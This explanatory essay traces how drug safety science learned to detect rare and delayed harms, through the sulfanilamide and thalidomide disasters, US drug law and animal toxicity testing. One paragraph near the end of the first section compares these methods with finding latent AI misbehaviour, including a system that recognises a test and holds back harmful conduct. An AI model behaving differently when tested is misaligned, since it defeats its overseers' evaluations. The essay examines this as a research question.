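# How drug safety science learned to find rare and delayed harms, and what carries over to AI

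## What makes a drug's harms hard to find

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harms caused by medicines, especially after a drug goes on sale. Most of its tools date from the 1930s to the 1990s, when medicine came to rely on animal toxicity tests, randomised trials (experiments in which chance decides who gets the treatment and who gets the comparison), doctors' reports of suspected drug injuries, and studies that followed users over months or years. Governments adopted many of these methods after disasters, chiefly the sulfanilamide poisonings of 1937 and the thalidomide birth defects of 1957 to 1962.

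According to Jick (2008), in *Learning how to control biases in studies to identify adverse effects*, almost everything that doctors knew before 1966 about the safety of medicines on the market was qualitative and came from anecdotes or from opinions based on a drug's known pharmacology. Jick, who began a large hospital surveillance programme in Boston that year, searched the medical literature for a valid method of measuring drug harms and found none. Part of the reason is that harms are hard to attribute to a drug. People take medicines because they are ill, and ill people get worse for many reasons that have nothing to do with the medicine.

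### Adverse events and adverse reactions

An adverse event is any harm that follows the use of a drug, whatever its cause. A patient who starts a painkiller on Monday and has a heart attack on Friday has had an adverse event. So has a patient who takes the same pill and catches pneumonia from a grandchild. An adverse reaction is a harmful, unintended effect that the drug causes at normal doses. Much of the work in drug safety is finding out which adverse events are adverse reactions.

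Regulators have had to write rules for cases where it is unclear whether a drug caused the harm. For experimental drugs, *IND safety reporting*, in the US government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines a "suspected adverse reaction" as an event for which some evidence points to the drug. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) goes further for drugs already on sale. It counts any event that a doctor or patient reports unprompted as a reaction for reporting purposes, even when the reporter gives no opinion about the cause. This makes it harder for a company to drop a report by disputing the link, but it also adds many coincidental events to the files. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* (Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues, 2018) explains that the European Union's definition of an adverse reaction has also included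 medication errors and misuse since 2012. The twentieth-century history mostly concerns the older definition, harm at normal doses.

Doctors often cannot tell whether a drug caused a single patient's illness. With a group of patients, they can compare the number of cases with the background rate, which is how often the illness occurs in people who did not take the drug. Suppose 100,000 people take a drug that injures one user in 1,000 each year, or 100 people in total. If the injury is an illness that otherwise strikes one person in 100,000 each year, doctors will see about 101 cases among the users instead of one. If the injury is a heart attack, and ten in every 1,000 people of the users' age have one each year anyway, doctors will see 1,100 cases instead of 1,000.

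A single case of the very rare illness is much stronger evidence against the drug than a single heart attack is. If *b* is the background rate and *e* is the rate of extra cases that the drug causes, then the drug's share of users' cases is *e* / (*b* + *e*). For the very rare illness that share is 99 per cent, so a doctor who suspects the drug will almost always be right. For the heart attacks it is 9 per cent, or one in eleven, and a doctor can't tell by examining the patients which of them the drug injured.

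Such a comparison is fair only if users and non-users are otherwise alike, and they seldom are. Jick points out that some medical condition always prompts the treatment, and that drug use also varies with age, sex, place and calendar year. These differences can create a false or distorted link between drug and illness, which is called confounding. For example, doctors prescribed rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller sold as Vioxx from 1999 to 2004, for rheumatic diseases. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) note in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases* that these diseases are themselves strong risk factors for heart disease. Users would therefore have had more heart attacks than non-users even if the drug had been harmless.

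How much the reason for treatment distorts a study depends on the harm. Stricker and Psaty (2004) argue in *Detection, verification, and quantification of adverse drug reactions* that it seldom distorts studies of rare reactions, because an unpredictable injury is usually unrelated to the disease being treated. For instance, fluoroquinolone antibiotics raise the risk of a ruptured Achilles tendon about fourfold, and they are not prescribed for tendon problems. The problem is worst when a drug's harm looks exactly like the disease it treats. Drugs for irregular heartbeat can also cause irregular heartbeat, so a doctor who sees a patient get worse has good reason to blame the disease.

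Latency, the time between exposure to a drug and the appearance of the harm, also makes harms hard to find. Jick and colleagues found in 1979 that taking oestrogen after the menopause raised the risk of cancer of the womb lining more than eightfold, but that the increase appeared only after four years of use. A study that followed women for one year would have missed the increase, however large and careful the study was.

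### Evidence from before and after sale

Before a drug goes on sale, evidence about its safety comes from animal studies and from trials in people. Trials are good at showing whether a drug works but show much less about its dangers, and Stricker and Psaty give several reasons. Trials are small, often with no more than 1,000 patients; *Studying the Evolving Knowledge of Adverse Drug Reactions* gives a range from a few hundred to about 3,000. They are too short for harms such as cancer to develop. They mostly enrol fairly healthy people with a single disease, and leave out pregnant women, children and the elderly. They also cannot cover all the other medicines that patients will take with the new one.

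Far more people take a drug once it is on sale than took it in trials. In a country of 60 million, Stricker and Psaty calculate, a drug that 1 per cent of the population takes in a year has 600,000 users. A reaction that strikes one user in 10,000 would then produce about 60 cases, compared with an average of 0.1 in a trial of 1,000 patients. But users are not randomly assigned to the drug, so confounding becomes a problem, and nobody counts the cases unless someone sets up a study. Stricker and Psaty describe the marketing of a new drug as in effect a large experiment on a population. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) report in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* that about 4 per cent of new drugs later leave the market because of serious harms that the earlier trials missed.

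### Frequency, latency and distinctiveness

Most drug harms can be sorted by how often they occur and how soon they appear. Here, a rare harm is one that affects fewer than about one user in 1,000, and a delayed harm is one that appears months, years or a generation after exposure.

| | Appears within days or weeks | Appears after months, years or a generation |
|---|---|---|
| **Strikes more than about 1 user in 1,000** | Dry cough from ACE inhibitors, a class of blood pressure drugs | Heart attacks and strokes from rofecoxib |
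| **Strikes fewer than about 1 user in 1,000** | Hepatitis from the antibiotic flucloxacillin | Vaginal cancer in the daughters of women who took the hormone diethylstilbestrol in pregnancy |

A third property, how distinctive a harm is, also affects how easily it is found. Eight cases of the cancer were enough to expose diethylstilbestrol, because vaginal cancer in a young woman was almost unknown. Coughs are common, and the one caused by the drug went unrecognised for several years, according to a study that Stricker and Psaty cite. On the first two properties alone, the cough should have been the easiest harm to find and the cancer the hardest.

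Jick draws the same contrast. When a drug often causes an illness that is otherwise very rare, as thalidomide did with phocomelia, a malformation of the limbs, doctors may recognise the link without a formal study. But when a drug adds only a few cases of a common illness, such as heart attacks in the elderly, even a randomised trial will miss them unless it is very large.

US regulations for drug trials follow this reasoning. The company must report even a single case of an illness that is uncommon and known to be strongly associated with drugs, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. One or more cases may be enough to require a report if the illness, such as a ruptured tendon, lacks that association but is uncommon among the people taking the drug. Individual cases do not count as evidence for illnesses that participants would often get anyway, so the company must report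 these only if they occur more often in the treated group than in a comparison group.

However, how distinctive an illness is depends on where doctors see it. The regulation lists liver injury among the telltale illnesses, while Stricker and Psaty class hepatitis as difficult because so many people get it from other causes. Both are probably right in their own setting. Doctors running a trial usually test participants' livers at the start, but a family doctor who sees a jaundiced patient may have no earlier test for comparison.

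A drug's harm can go unnoticed when it looks like an ordinary illness, as happened with rofecoxib. More than 80 million people took the drug, and in one long trial it caused 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients without previous heart disease, which is far from rare. Moslemzadeh and colleagues multiply the two figures to get a potential 1.3 million extra events worldwide. This is a crude estimate, since many patients must have taken the drug for less time than the trial's participants did. Yet Patadia and colleagues found that the World Health Organization's database of suspected reactions received its first report of a heart attack naming rofecoxib only in the last quarter of 2003, more than four years after the drug's approval. The database eventually held 2,422 such reports. In 93 per cent of them, the heart attack happened before the manufacturer withdrew the drug in September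 2004, but the doctors who saw these patients had not connected it with rofecoxib, and the report came only after the withdrawal.

A trial had shown an excess of heart attacks as early as 2000, but its readers explained the difference by saying that the comparison drug, naproxen, protected the heart.

### American medicines before 1938

For the first third of the twentieth century, US law allowed companies to sell a new drug without first testing it on animals or people. According to Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 allowed the forerunner of today's Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to seize adulterated or misbranded products, and required makers to list eleven dangerous ingredients, including opium and alcohol, on the label. In 1911 the Supreme Court narrowed the act in a case about a product called Dr. Johnson's Cure for Cancer, ruling that the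 ban on false statements covered a medicine's identity and ingredients but not its claims to cure. Congress responded in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which prohibited false claims of cure only if the seller intended to defraud.

A lethal product could therefore be sold legally if its label was accurate. Radithor, a tonic containing radium, killed the businessman Eben Byers, but it was legal because the label correctly described it as radioactive water, according to the FDA's *80 Years of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*. Dinitrophenol, an industrial chemical that people took to lose weight, caused cataracts and fatal blood disorders. The law did not cover it at all, because weight loss counted as cosmetic. The nearest thing to a safety review was voluntary. From 1905, the American Medical Association evaluated drugs for makers who wanted its seal, but it had no money for clinical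 studies and relied on the judgement of eminent specialists.

Sellers offered testimonials as evidence. Most sick people recover whatever they take, and some of them write to thank the maker of the last medicine they took. Customers who died could not write, so their cases were missing from the letters. Testimonials therefore don't show how many customers there were, what happened to the others, or how they would have fared without the medicine.

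Banbar, a diabetes remedy made of milk sugar and horsetail, stayed on sale after insulin had made the disease treatable. When the government prosecuted its maker, Leo Banks Barlett of Pittsburgh, he showed the jury letters from thankful customers. Officials matched some of them with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The jury still found him not guilty, as the National Library of Medicine's *Alleged misbranding of Banbar* (1934) records. The FDA's *100 Years of Insulin* explains that he had persuaded the jury that he believed in his product. Banbar remained on the market until a 1938 law removed the need to prove fraud.

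The officials traced what had happened to the letter-writers, which amounted to a rough follow-up study decades before such studies became routine. They had to do this because the harm had no distinctive sign. When a diabetic takes the remedy in place of insulin and dies of diabetes, the death seems to be caused by the disease alone.

### Two questions

After the sulfanilamide deaths, Congress passed a law in 1938 that required companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. The law did not specify which tests to run, and no test of the time could have found a cancer that takes years to develop or a reaction in one user out of 10,000.

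The other question is whether medicine's methods also work for finding latent misbehaviour in AI systems. This is harmful conduct that a system is disposed to but does not show in ordinary testing, because the conduct is rare, needs a trigger or is held back by the system. Rare misbehaviour is hard to find for much the same reason as a rare drug reaction, since either may appear only when a large number of cases are observed. A trigger that no tester thinks to try resembles a drug combination that no trial included. It is harder to find a medical parallel for conduct that a system holds back, because a drug acts on the body in the same way whether or not anyone is studying it, while an AI system may recognise a test and behave differently.

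## The sulfanilamide and thalidomide disasters

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide, the first sulfa drug, worked very well against streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely for some time as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid version. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory tested the mixture only for flavour, appearance and fragrance (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). In early September the company began sending it out across the country as Elixir Sulfanilamide, in 633 shipments.

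Diethylene glycol poisons the kidneys. Patients, many of them children with sore throats, stopped passing urine and suffered severe pain, vomiting and convulsions for one to three weeks. Medical journals had already published studies indicating that the chemical was toxic, and a few simple animal experiments would have shown that the elixir could kill.

On 11 October, about five weeks after the first shipments, the American Medical Association received reports from doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, that an unfamiliar sulfanilamide compound had killed several people. The association's laboratory obtained samples, identified diethylene glycol as the poison and issued warnings through newspapers and radio. The FDA heard of the deaths only on 14 October, from a doctor in New York. One of its inspectors then confirmed that eight children and one adult had died after taking the elixir.

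The cause was fairly easy to find. The victims fell ill soon after taking the medicine, and a sore throat does not normally lead to kidney failure. Doctors could also compare them with patients who took sulfanilamide as tablets, who did not die in this way. The company's owner, Samuel Massengill, nevertheless told customers that the sulfanilamide, not the solvent, might be to blame. Time reported that pathologists working for the FDA in St. Louis had ruled this out for the 73 deaths traced by then.

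Recovering the elixir and counting the victims was much harder. The company had already telegraphed more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors to ask for the product back, but without telling them that it was lethal. The FDA made the company send a stronger message and put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search. They checked thousands of order slips and questioned the firm's 200 salesmen, one of whom talked only after the Texas authorities had jailed him. Some prescriptions identified the patient only by a note such as "Betty Jane, 9 months old". The searchers recovered 234 of the 240 gallons. Patients had drunk the other six gallons or so, which killed more than 100 of them.

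Some of the people who had supplied the elixir hid what they knew. A druggist in Georgia told an inspector that one customer had taken it, without ill effects. But more was missing from the returned bottle than that customer had bought, and the inspector found that two other buyers had died. A doctor in South Carolina said that none of his five patients had died, when four had. A count that relied on doctors to come forward would have missed these deaths.

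Sources differ slightly on the number of deaths. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) gives 107, while *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995) and the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy give 105, the figure used from here on. According to the institute, physicians had prescribed the elixir to the vast majority of those who died.

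The FDA could seize the elixir only for misbranding, because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not. If the company had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the agency would have had no authority to recover it. Massengill, the firm's owner, said, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part." Watkins, the chemist who had formulated the elixir, killed himself.

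### The 1938 Act

President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. Before selling a new drug, a company now had to send the FDA an application that listed the drug's ingredients, described how it was made, and reported the tests that showed it was safe. The 1995 history describes this as a change in the agency's job, from confiscating adulterated drugs to overseeing the evaluation of new ones.

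However, the law let a company start selling a new drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days, which the agency could extend to 180, even if nobody had reviewed the application. Junod explains that Congress set this default because it presumed most drugs would reach the market. In *Autobiographical Reflections*, Frances Kelsey, who joined the FDA in 1960, recalls that reviewers got a reminder on the fifty-ninth day, and that she had heard of one drug being allowed onto the market because nobody answered in time.

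The Act also left the testing of drugs on people almost unsupervised. It let the FDA make rules for drugs still under study, but according to Junod the agency did not use this power to regulate clinical trials until 1961. The FDA could ask for animal studies when it reviewed an application, but companies did not have to do them before giving a drug to people. A company could therefore distribute an unapproved drug to large numbers of doctors as long as it called this a trial.

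### What Grünenthal tested and sold

Thalidomide was a sedative from the West German company Chemie Grünenthal. In 1956 the company's researchers reported that it calmed mice and that doses above 5,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight did not kill them. Phenobarbitone, a common sedative of the time, killed half the animals at 300 milligrams per kilogram. The researchers concluded that they had found a sleeping pill that nobody could use for suicide.

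They had not measured how much of the drug reached the animals' blood. Thalidomide dissolves poorly in water, and *The History of Thalidomide* attributes its apparent harmlessness to how little the mice absorbed. George Somers, the chief pharmacologist at Distillers, which sold the drug in Britain, suspected this when he repeated the tests. He later gave mice a finely ground form in sugar solution, like a syrup that Grünenthal was selling for children, and found it highly toxic.

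The first published study in people was no better. It covered 300 patients, had no comparison group and did not record how long they took the drug. Nobody gave thalidomide to pregnant animals before it went on sale. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, reports Grünenthal's defence that it tested the drug by the standards of the time, and adds that people still dispute which tests it did. Two years before the thalidomide paper, however, the developer of another sedative, meprobamate, had mated rats that were taking the drug and examined their young. This counts against the company because it shows that the idea of such tests already existed, although one study does not prove that they were standard.

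Grünenthal first sold thalidomide in November 1956 as an ingredient in a flu remedy called Grippex. In 1957 it began selling the drug on its own as Contergan, which West Germans could at first buy without a prescription. The company advertised the drug as completely harmless. According to The Conversation, Contergan became West Germany's leading sedative, with five times the sales of its nearest competitor. Companies sold thalidomide in 46 countries, and doctors also began to prescribe it for morning sickness.

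The first harm doctors noticed was nerve damage in the patients who took the drug. From April 1959 pharmacists and physicians told Grünenthal's representatives about patients with cold hands and feet, tingling and giddiness. In October a neurologist named Voss wrote to the company about three patients who had developed nerve inflammation after a year on Contergan, and it replied that no such effects had come to its notice. Voss presented his cases at a congress in April 1960. The company tried to persuade another neurologist, Frenkel, to withdraw or delay a paper on 20 patients, which was not published until May 1961. By the end of that month, two years after the first reports, doctors had linked at least 1,300 cases to the drug, and Grünenthal was taking steps to restrict it to prescription.

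### How doctors traced the malformations

Thalidomide is also a teratogen, a substance that causes malformations in the embryo. Vargesson gives the dangerous period as days 20 to 36 after fertilisation, when a woman may not yet know she is pregnant. Thalidomide taken then can stop the arms or legs from growing and damage the ears, eyes, heart and other organs. The mother usually feels nothing worse than drowsiness, and doctors see the harm in the baby about eight months later.

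The first child affected by thalidomide was born in December 1956. The father worked for Grünenthal and had brought home samples for his wife. In 1959 a Munich gynaecologist described a baby with phocomelia, in which the hands or feet grow almost directly from the trunk. He could find no similar case in the German literature, or in the records that a Bavarian institution for disabled children had kept since 1913. In September 1960 two other doctors presented the cases of two badly malformed children born on consecutive days in the same small town.

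By 1961 doctors could see that there was an epidemic. A clinic in Krefeld that had treated four children with limb deformities in the whole of the 1950s saw 13 in ten months. The paediatrician Widukind Lenz searched Hamburg's birth records and found one case of phocomelia among 212,000 births from 1930 to 1955, then eight among the 6,420 births between September 1960 and October 1961. Eight cases were too many to be chance when the background rate was so low. But the figures did not show what the cause was, and Lenz considered X-rays, radiation from televisions, nuclear fallout and attempted abortions.

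In August 1961 the paediatrician H. Weicker had details of 20 cases, and in five of them the mother had mentioned Contergan, the German brand of thalidomide. He had been asking American hospitals whether they were seeing the same deformities, and Kelsey recalls that only one centre, in Cincinnati, reported any. Weicker dismissed thalidomide as a suspect because he believed it was on general sale in the United States, where it should then have caused an epidemic too. His reasoning was sound, but the drug was not on general sale there. The William S. Merrell Company, based in Cincinnati, was giving it to local doctors to try on their patients.

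The other obstacle was that mothers often did not remember taking the drug. When Lenz asked one family about drugs taken in pregnancy, they listed ten but not Contergan. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that about 20 per cent of the mothers mentioned the drug on his first questionnaires, and half did when he asked about it by name. According to Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*, he changed his approach after visiting two families on 11 and 12 November 1961. Both mentioned Contergan, and one of the fathers suspected it because he had read that it damaged nerves. Lenz then telephoned Karl Schulte-Hillen, a father who had been helping him with the search. Schulte-Hillen's wife at first could not remember taking the drug, but then recalled that the whole family had taken a sedative after her father's funeral,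 when she was one month pregnant.

Later checks raised the proportion further. Lenz and his colleague Knapp reported in 1962 that 41 of 46 mothers of children with missing or shortened limbs had taken thalidomide, according to teaching slides from the University of Pittsburgh. But parents searching for an explanation may agree too readily when asked directly about a drug, so it helps to know how many mothers of healthy children would also say yes. Weicker, who had by then gone back to his files, made that comparison and found that 34 of 50 mothers of malformed children (68 per cent) had taken the drug, compared with 2 of 90 other mothers (2 per cent). Faulty memory could hardly account for such a large gap.

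Lenz also had evidence that did not depend on anyone's memory. He plotted the number of malformed babies against sales of thalidomide and found that the two curves had the same shape, with the births about eight months behind. The delay is stronger evidence than the shape, because any product that became popular in the late 1950s would have had a rising sales curve. A pregnancy lasts about 266 days from fertilisation, so the effects of a drug that causes damage between days 20 and 36 should appear at birth 230 to 246 days later, or about eight months. Lenz and Knapp (1962) added in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie* that other kinds of malformation had not become more common in Hamburg over the same period.

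Some experts still doubted that thalidomide caused the birth defects. In April 1962 Josef Warkany, perhaps the leading authority on birth defects, pointed out that some women who took the drug had healthy babies, while some mothers of affected children said they had never taken it. It turned out that women who took it only after the sensitive weeks of pregnancy could have healthy babies, and that some mothers had taken it unknowingly in mixtures not labelled as containing it. Warkany accepted the link when the epidemic ended after the drug's withdrawal. Time reported that when Grünenthal's executives went on trial in West Germany in 1968, the defence still argued that statistics cannot prove a cause and that nobody knew how the drug worked in the body. Lenz answered that thalidomide produced the same defect in monkeys, and that doctors could not ethically seek such proof in people.

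### McBride, and the withdrawal

William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, had reached the same conclusion months earlier from three births. His hospital delivered 4,000 babies a year, and he had never seen phocomelia there. Between 4 May and 8 June 1961 he saw three babies with similar limb defects. He found from the mothers' notes that the only drug they had taken was Distaval, the local brand of thalidomide. On 13 June he persuaded the hospital to stop using it.

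His warning went no further for five months. McBride twice asked a professor of pharmacology to test the drug on animals, but the professor thought the evidence did not justify the expense. McBride also told the Australian representatives of Distillers, who promised to pass on his concern, and the London office received their report on 21 November 1961. His letter to *The Lancet* appeared on 16 December, after the drug's withdrawal. In it he wrote that almost 20 per cent of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide in pregnancy had multiple severe abnormalities, whereas about 1.5 per cent of all babies have some congenital abnormality. In 1963 he published a fuller count. Only 41 babies had been exposed in the first 16 weeks of pregnancy, but 14 of them (34 per cent) had limb defects, compared with 52 of the 21,485 other babies born in the area (0.24 per cent).

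In Germany, Lenz telephoned Grünenthal on 15 November and wrote to the company the next day. That weekend he told a meeting of paediatricians that he suspected a drug, which he did not name, and that every month of delay would mean dozens more damaged babies. At meetings over the following week, Grünenthal's representatives warned him of legal consequences if his accusations were false. On 24 November they agreed to add a pregnancy warning to the label. State health officials thought this was not enough and decided to stop sales, and on 26 November the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* published the story. Grünenthal withdrew Contergan within days, and Distillers withdrew it in Britain at about the same time.

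Four years had passed since Contergan's launch, but only about two weeks since Lenz visited the two families, so most of the delay came before anyone asked mothers about the drug. More than 10,000 children were born with malformations, and nobody knows how many other pregnancies the drug ended.

### Kelsey's review

Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in September 1960. The FDA assigned the application to Kelsey, who had been there for a month, because her supervisors expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review. Kelsey and two other reviewers, a chemist and a pharmacologist, all found gaps in it. The pharmacologist asked how well the body absorbed the drug. Kelsey thought the company claimed far more than its evidence supported, since many of the roughly 30 doctors' reports were more like testimonials than studies. She told Merrell that the application was incomplete,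 which stopped the drug from going on sale when the 60-day review period ended. Merrell sent more material, and she found that incomplete too.

Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, who described four patients with nerve damage after long use of thalidomide. She did not think a simple sleeping pill should do this. She asked Merrell for more evidence that the drug was safe and asked the company to check American patients who had taken it for months. In May she wrote that the company seemed to have known about the problem and not disclosed it openly.

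The nerve damage led her to ask about pregnancy. While working with quinine and pregnant rabbits during the Second World War, she had learned that the foetus cannot break down the drug as the adult can. Doctors had also recently found that some medicines were especially dangerous to newborns. She reasoned that if a few months of thalidomide could injure an adult's nerves, it might well harm a child exposed for up to nine months. Merrell knew of no problems, but it had studied the drug only in late pregnancy, when the limbs have already formed. The study was also very poor. Its named author, the Cincinnati obstetrician Ray Nulsen, later admitted that a Merrell employee had written the paper, and that he had passed on his results by telephone, over lunch or while playing golf.

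Kelsey did not predict the malformations. She writes that her objections were largely theoretical, and that she was very surprised when Merrell telephoned on 30 November 1961 with the news from Germany. She held the drug back for 14 months because nobody had shown that it was safe, and during that time doctors in other countries discovered that it caused malformations. The outcome depended a good deal on the reviewer. Helen Taussig, an American heart specialist who had examined affected children in Germany, was convinced that the US system would have let the drug through.

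Thalidomide reached American patients despite the review. When Kelsey asked who was testing the drug, Merrell gave her a list of 30 or 40 doctors, but it had sent samples to more than 1,000. It had told many of them that the drug would soon go on sale and that they did not need to worry much about keeping records. Tantibanchachai puts the total at more than 2.5 million tablets, given to about 20,000 patients, including at least 207 pregnant women. Merrell sent its first warning letter, in December 1961, only to the doctors on the short list. The FDA did not get the full list until 25 April 1962, five months after the German withdrawal.

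FDA inspectors then visited the doctors one by one. Kelsey recalls about 17 affected births in the United States, roughly half of them to women who had obtained the drug abroad. She does not think this was every case, because doctors had handed out the tablets casually, to patients they might never see again, and the inspectors could not count miscarriages.

### The rules of 1962 and 1963

Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October 1962, and new rules for investigational drugs took effect in February 1963. Together they closed the gaps that Merrell had used.

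| | Under the 1938 Act | After the 1962 law and 1963 rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Before human trials** | The company did not need the FDA's permission | The company must first send the FDA its chemistry, animal results and trial plan |
| **Doctors testing the drug** | The FDA might not know who they were | The company must name them, and they must keep records |
| **Patients in trials** | Doctors need not tell them that the drug was experimental | Doctors must obtain their consent |
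| **Harms** | The company had no general duty to report them | The company must report them, and must report alarming ones in trials immediately |
| **Sale** | Allowed if the FDA did not object in time | Allowed only once the FDA has approved the drug |

Under the law in the last row, a drug could no longer go on sale just because the FDA had not objected; the agency had to approve it first. Companies also had to prove that a drug worked, which did much to spread the use of randomised trials.

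Companies now tested new drugs in phases. They began with a small number of people to find out how the body handled the drug and what dose it could tolerate, went on to small groups of patients, and ended with larger trials. Testing in phases limits how many people a very toxic drug can injure before someone notices, but it does much less to protect against rare harms.

The consent requirement came directly from the visits to Merrell's doctors. Many mothers had not known they were taking an experimental drug, and some of the doctors had not properly understood this either. Senator Jacob Javits of New York asked whether people knew when they were getting such drugs, and Congress added the clause at the last minute.

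The new rules needed enforcement. Kelsey, who became head of the branch that reviewed applications for human trials, writes that companies later distributed another experimental drug, dimethyl sulfoxide, as widely as thalidomide, and that the FDA again learned the doctors' names only afterwards. Her staff also compared some doctors' records with the results submitted to the FDA and found serious discrepancies, including falsified data. In 1967 the agency set up a separate unit to inspect the people who ran trials.

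Critics complained that the amendments slowed the development of new medicines and made them more expensive. Figures from Tantibanchachai seem to support them. The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the amendments and 15.7 a year in the decade after. But the fall alone doesn't prove the critics right, because it doesn't show how many of the missing drugs would have helped anyone. Meadows quotes an FDA official who says that many drugs on the market before 1962 did not work for the uses on their labels.

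In Britain, where *Time* reported more than 1,000 affected children, the government responded by creating the Committee on the Safety of Drugs. The committee reviewed new medicines before sale. Companies at first cooperated voluntarily, and Parliament gave drug licensing a legal basis in 1968. Britain also introduced the Yellow Card, a form doctors use to report suspected reactions, as Vandenbroucke describes in an article for the James Lind Library.

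### Whether the disasters caused the laws

Congress already had a reform bill before it in both the sulfanilamide and thalidomide cases, although people often say that these disasters produced the 1938 Act and the 1962 amendments. Meadows dates the first bill to replace the 1906 Act to 1933, four years before the sulfanilamide elixir. Senator Estes Kefauver was holding hearings on drug prices, exaggerated advertising and weak evidence of effectiveness before most Americans had heard of thalidomide.

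Both bills were also in trouble. By 1937 the supporters and opponents of reform had settled most of their arguments, but the bill had stalled. Kefauver later said that his bill was losing momentum in July 1962, when he alerted the press to thalidomide to revive it. Kelsey remembers that five or six years of fighting over the drug laws "suddenly melted away", and that the amendments then passed unanimously. So the disasters at least determined when the laws passed, though we can't know whether Congress would have passed them later anyway.

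The disasters also influenced the content of the laws, though unevenly. Ballentine writes that, to prevent another case like the elixir, Congress added the section requiring evidence that new drugs were safe before they were sold. Without the deaths, the 1938 Act might have dealt mainly with labels and false claims. The clearest example of thalidomide's influence on the 1962 law is the consent clause. The requirement to prove effectiveness came from Kefauver's hearings and had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative.

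Harm alone had not moved Congress to act. The slimming drug dinitrophenol had been killing and blinding people for several years before 1937, and the FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, complained that it was still doing so. Its victims were scattered over years, whereas the elixir killed 105 people, many of them children, within about two months, and chemists identified the poison within days. The public could see what had happened and who had sold it. Thalidomide's effects were just as visible once Lenz and McBride had identified the cause.

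## Animal toxicity testing

The 1938 Act left companies to choose their own safety tests. Over the next four decades, the FDA and regulators abroad drew up a list of studies, often adding one after a disaster showed that the existing ones were inadequate. By the 1990s, a company that wanted to sell a drug for long-term use had to carry out roughly the following studies, although some regulators were already dropping the first.

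| Test | Subjects and doses | What researchers look for | When it became standard, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lethal dose (LD50)** | Groups of rodents get a single dose, at rising levels | The dose that kills half the animals | After 1927, to rank the toxicity of medicines |
| **Repeated dose** | A rodent and a non-rodent, usually rats and dogs, get daily doses for weeks or months | Illness, changes in the blood, damaged organs | After 1938, to supply the evidence of safety that the Act required |
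| **Reproduction** | Rats and rabbits get the drug around mating, pregnancy and birth | Infertility, dead or malformed young | Mid-1960s, because of thalidomide |
| **Gene mutation (Ames test)** | Bacteria grow in contact with the drug | Mutations | 1970s and 1980s, as a quick warning of cancer |
| **Cancer** | Rats and mice get daily doses for about two years | Tumours | 1960s and 1970s, because human cancers take so long to appear |

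### What the tests measure

The British pharmacologist J. W. Trevan introduced the LD50, the dose that kills half the animals tested, in 1927. According to *Analysis of Public Oral Toxicity Data from REACH Registrations 2008–2014*, laboratories at first used up to 150 animals per substance. In 1981, a guideline from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) set the number at 45. The toxicologist Gerhard Zbinden called the test "a ritual mass execution of animals", and in 2002 the OECD replaced it with methods that need 8 to 12 animals. A doctor can learn little from an LD50 because it covers only death soon after a single dose. In Grünenthal's tests, mice survived enormous doses of thalidomide, but this revealed nothing about the drug's effects on nerves or embryos.

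Repeated-dose studies are closer to how patients take medicines. Animals get the drug every day for 28 days, 90 days or longer, usually at three dose levels, while a control group gets none. Researchers weigh the animals, test their blood, and at the end kill them and examine their organs under a microscope. They set the top dose high enough to make the animals ill, to see which organ the drug damages first. The highest dose at which they find no harm is called the no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL.

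High doses also make up for small groups of animals. A harm that affects one animal in 1,000 at the human dose will almost never appear among 20 rats, but it may appear in several of them at 50 times that dose. This works only if the harm becomes more common as the dose rises, which isn't true of many of the rare reactions that force drugs off the market.

A dose identified as a NOAEL can still cause harm that the study was too small to detect. If a dose injures one animal in ten, a group of ten animals will show no injuries 35 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of ten). Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013), in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, note that smaller groups and fewer dose levels tend to give a higher NOAEL, so poor studies tend to make a chemical look safer. They add that the effect at the NOAEL was as high as 25 per cent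 in some cases.

Reproductive studies cover fertility, the period when the embryo's organs form, and the time around birth. To study organ formation, guidelines at first required dosing on days 6 to 15 of a rat's pregnancy and days 6 to 19 of a rabbit's, according to *Review of the state of science*. Researchers then remove the young shortly before birth and check them for malformations. *Protecting Children from Environmental Toxins* says the FDA asked for two species because thalidomide deformed rabbits but not rats. The FDA's guidelines covered visible abnormalities but not behaviour. Japan and Britain added behavioural tests in the mid-1970s, after mercury poisoned people around Minamata Bay in Japan.

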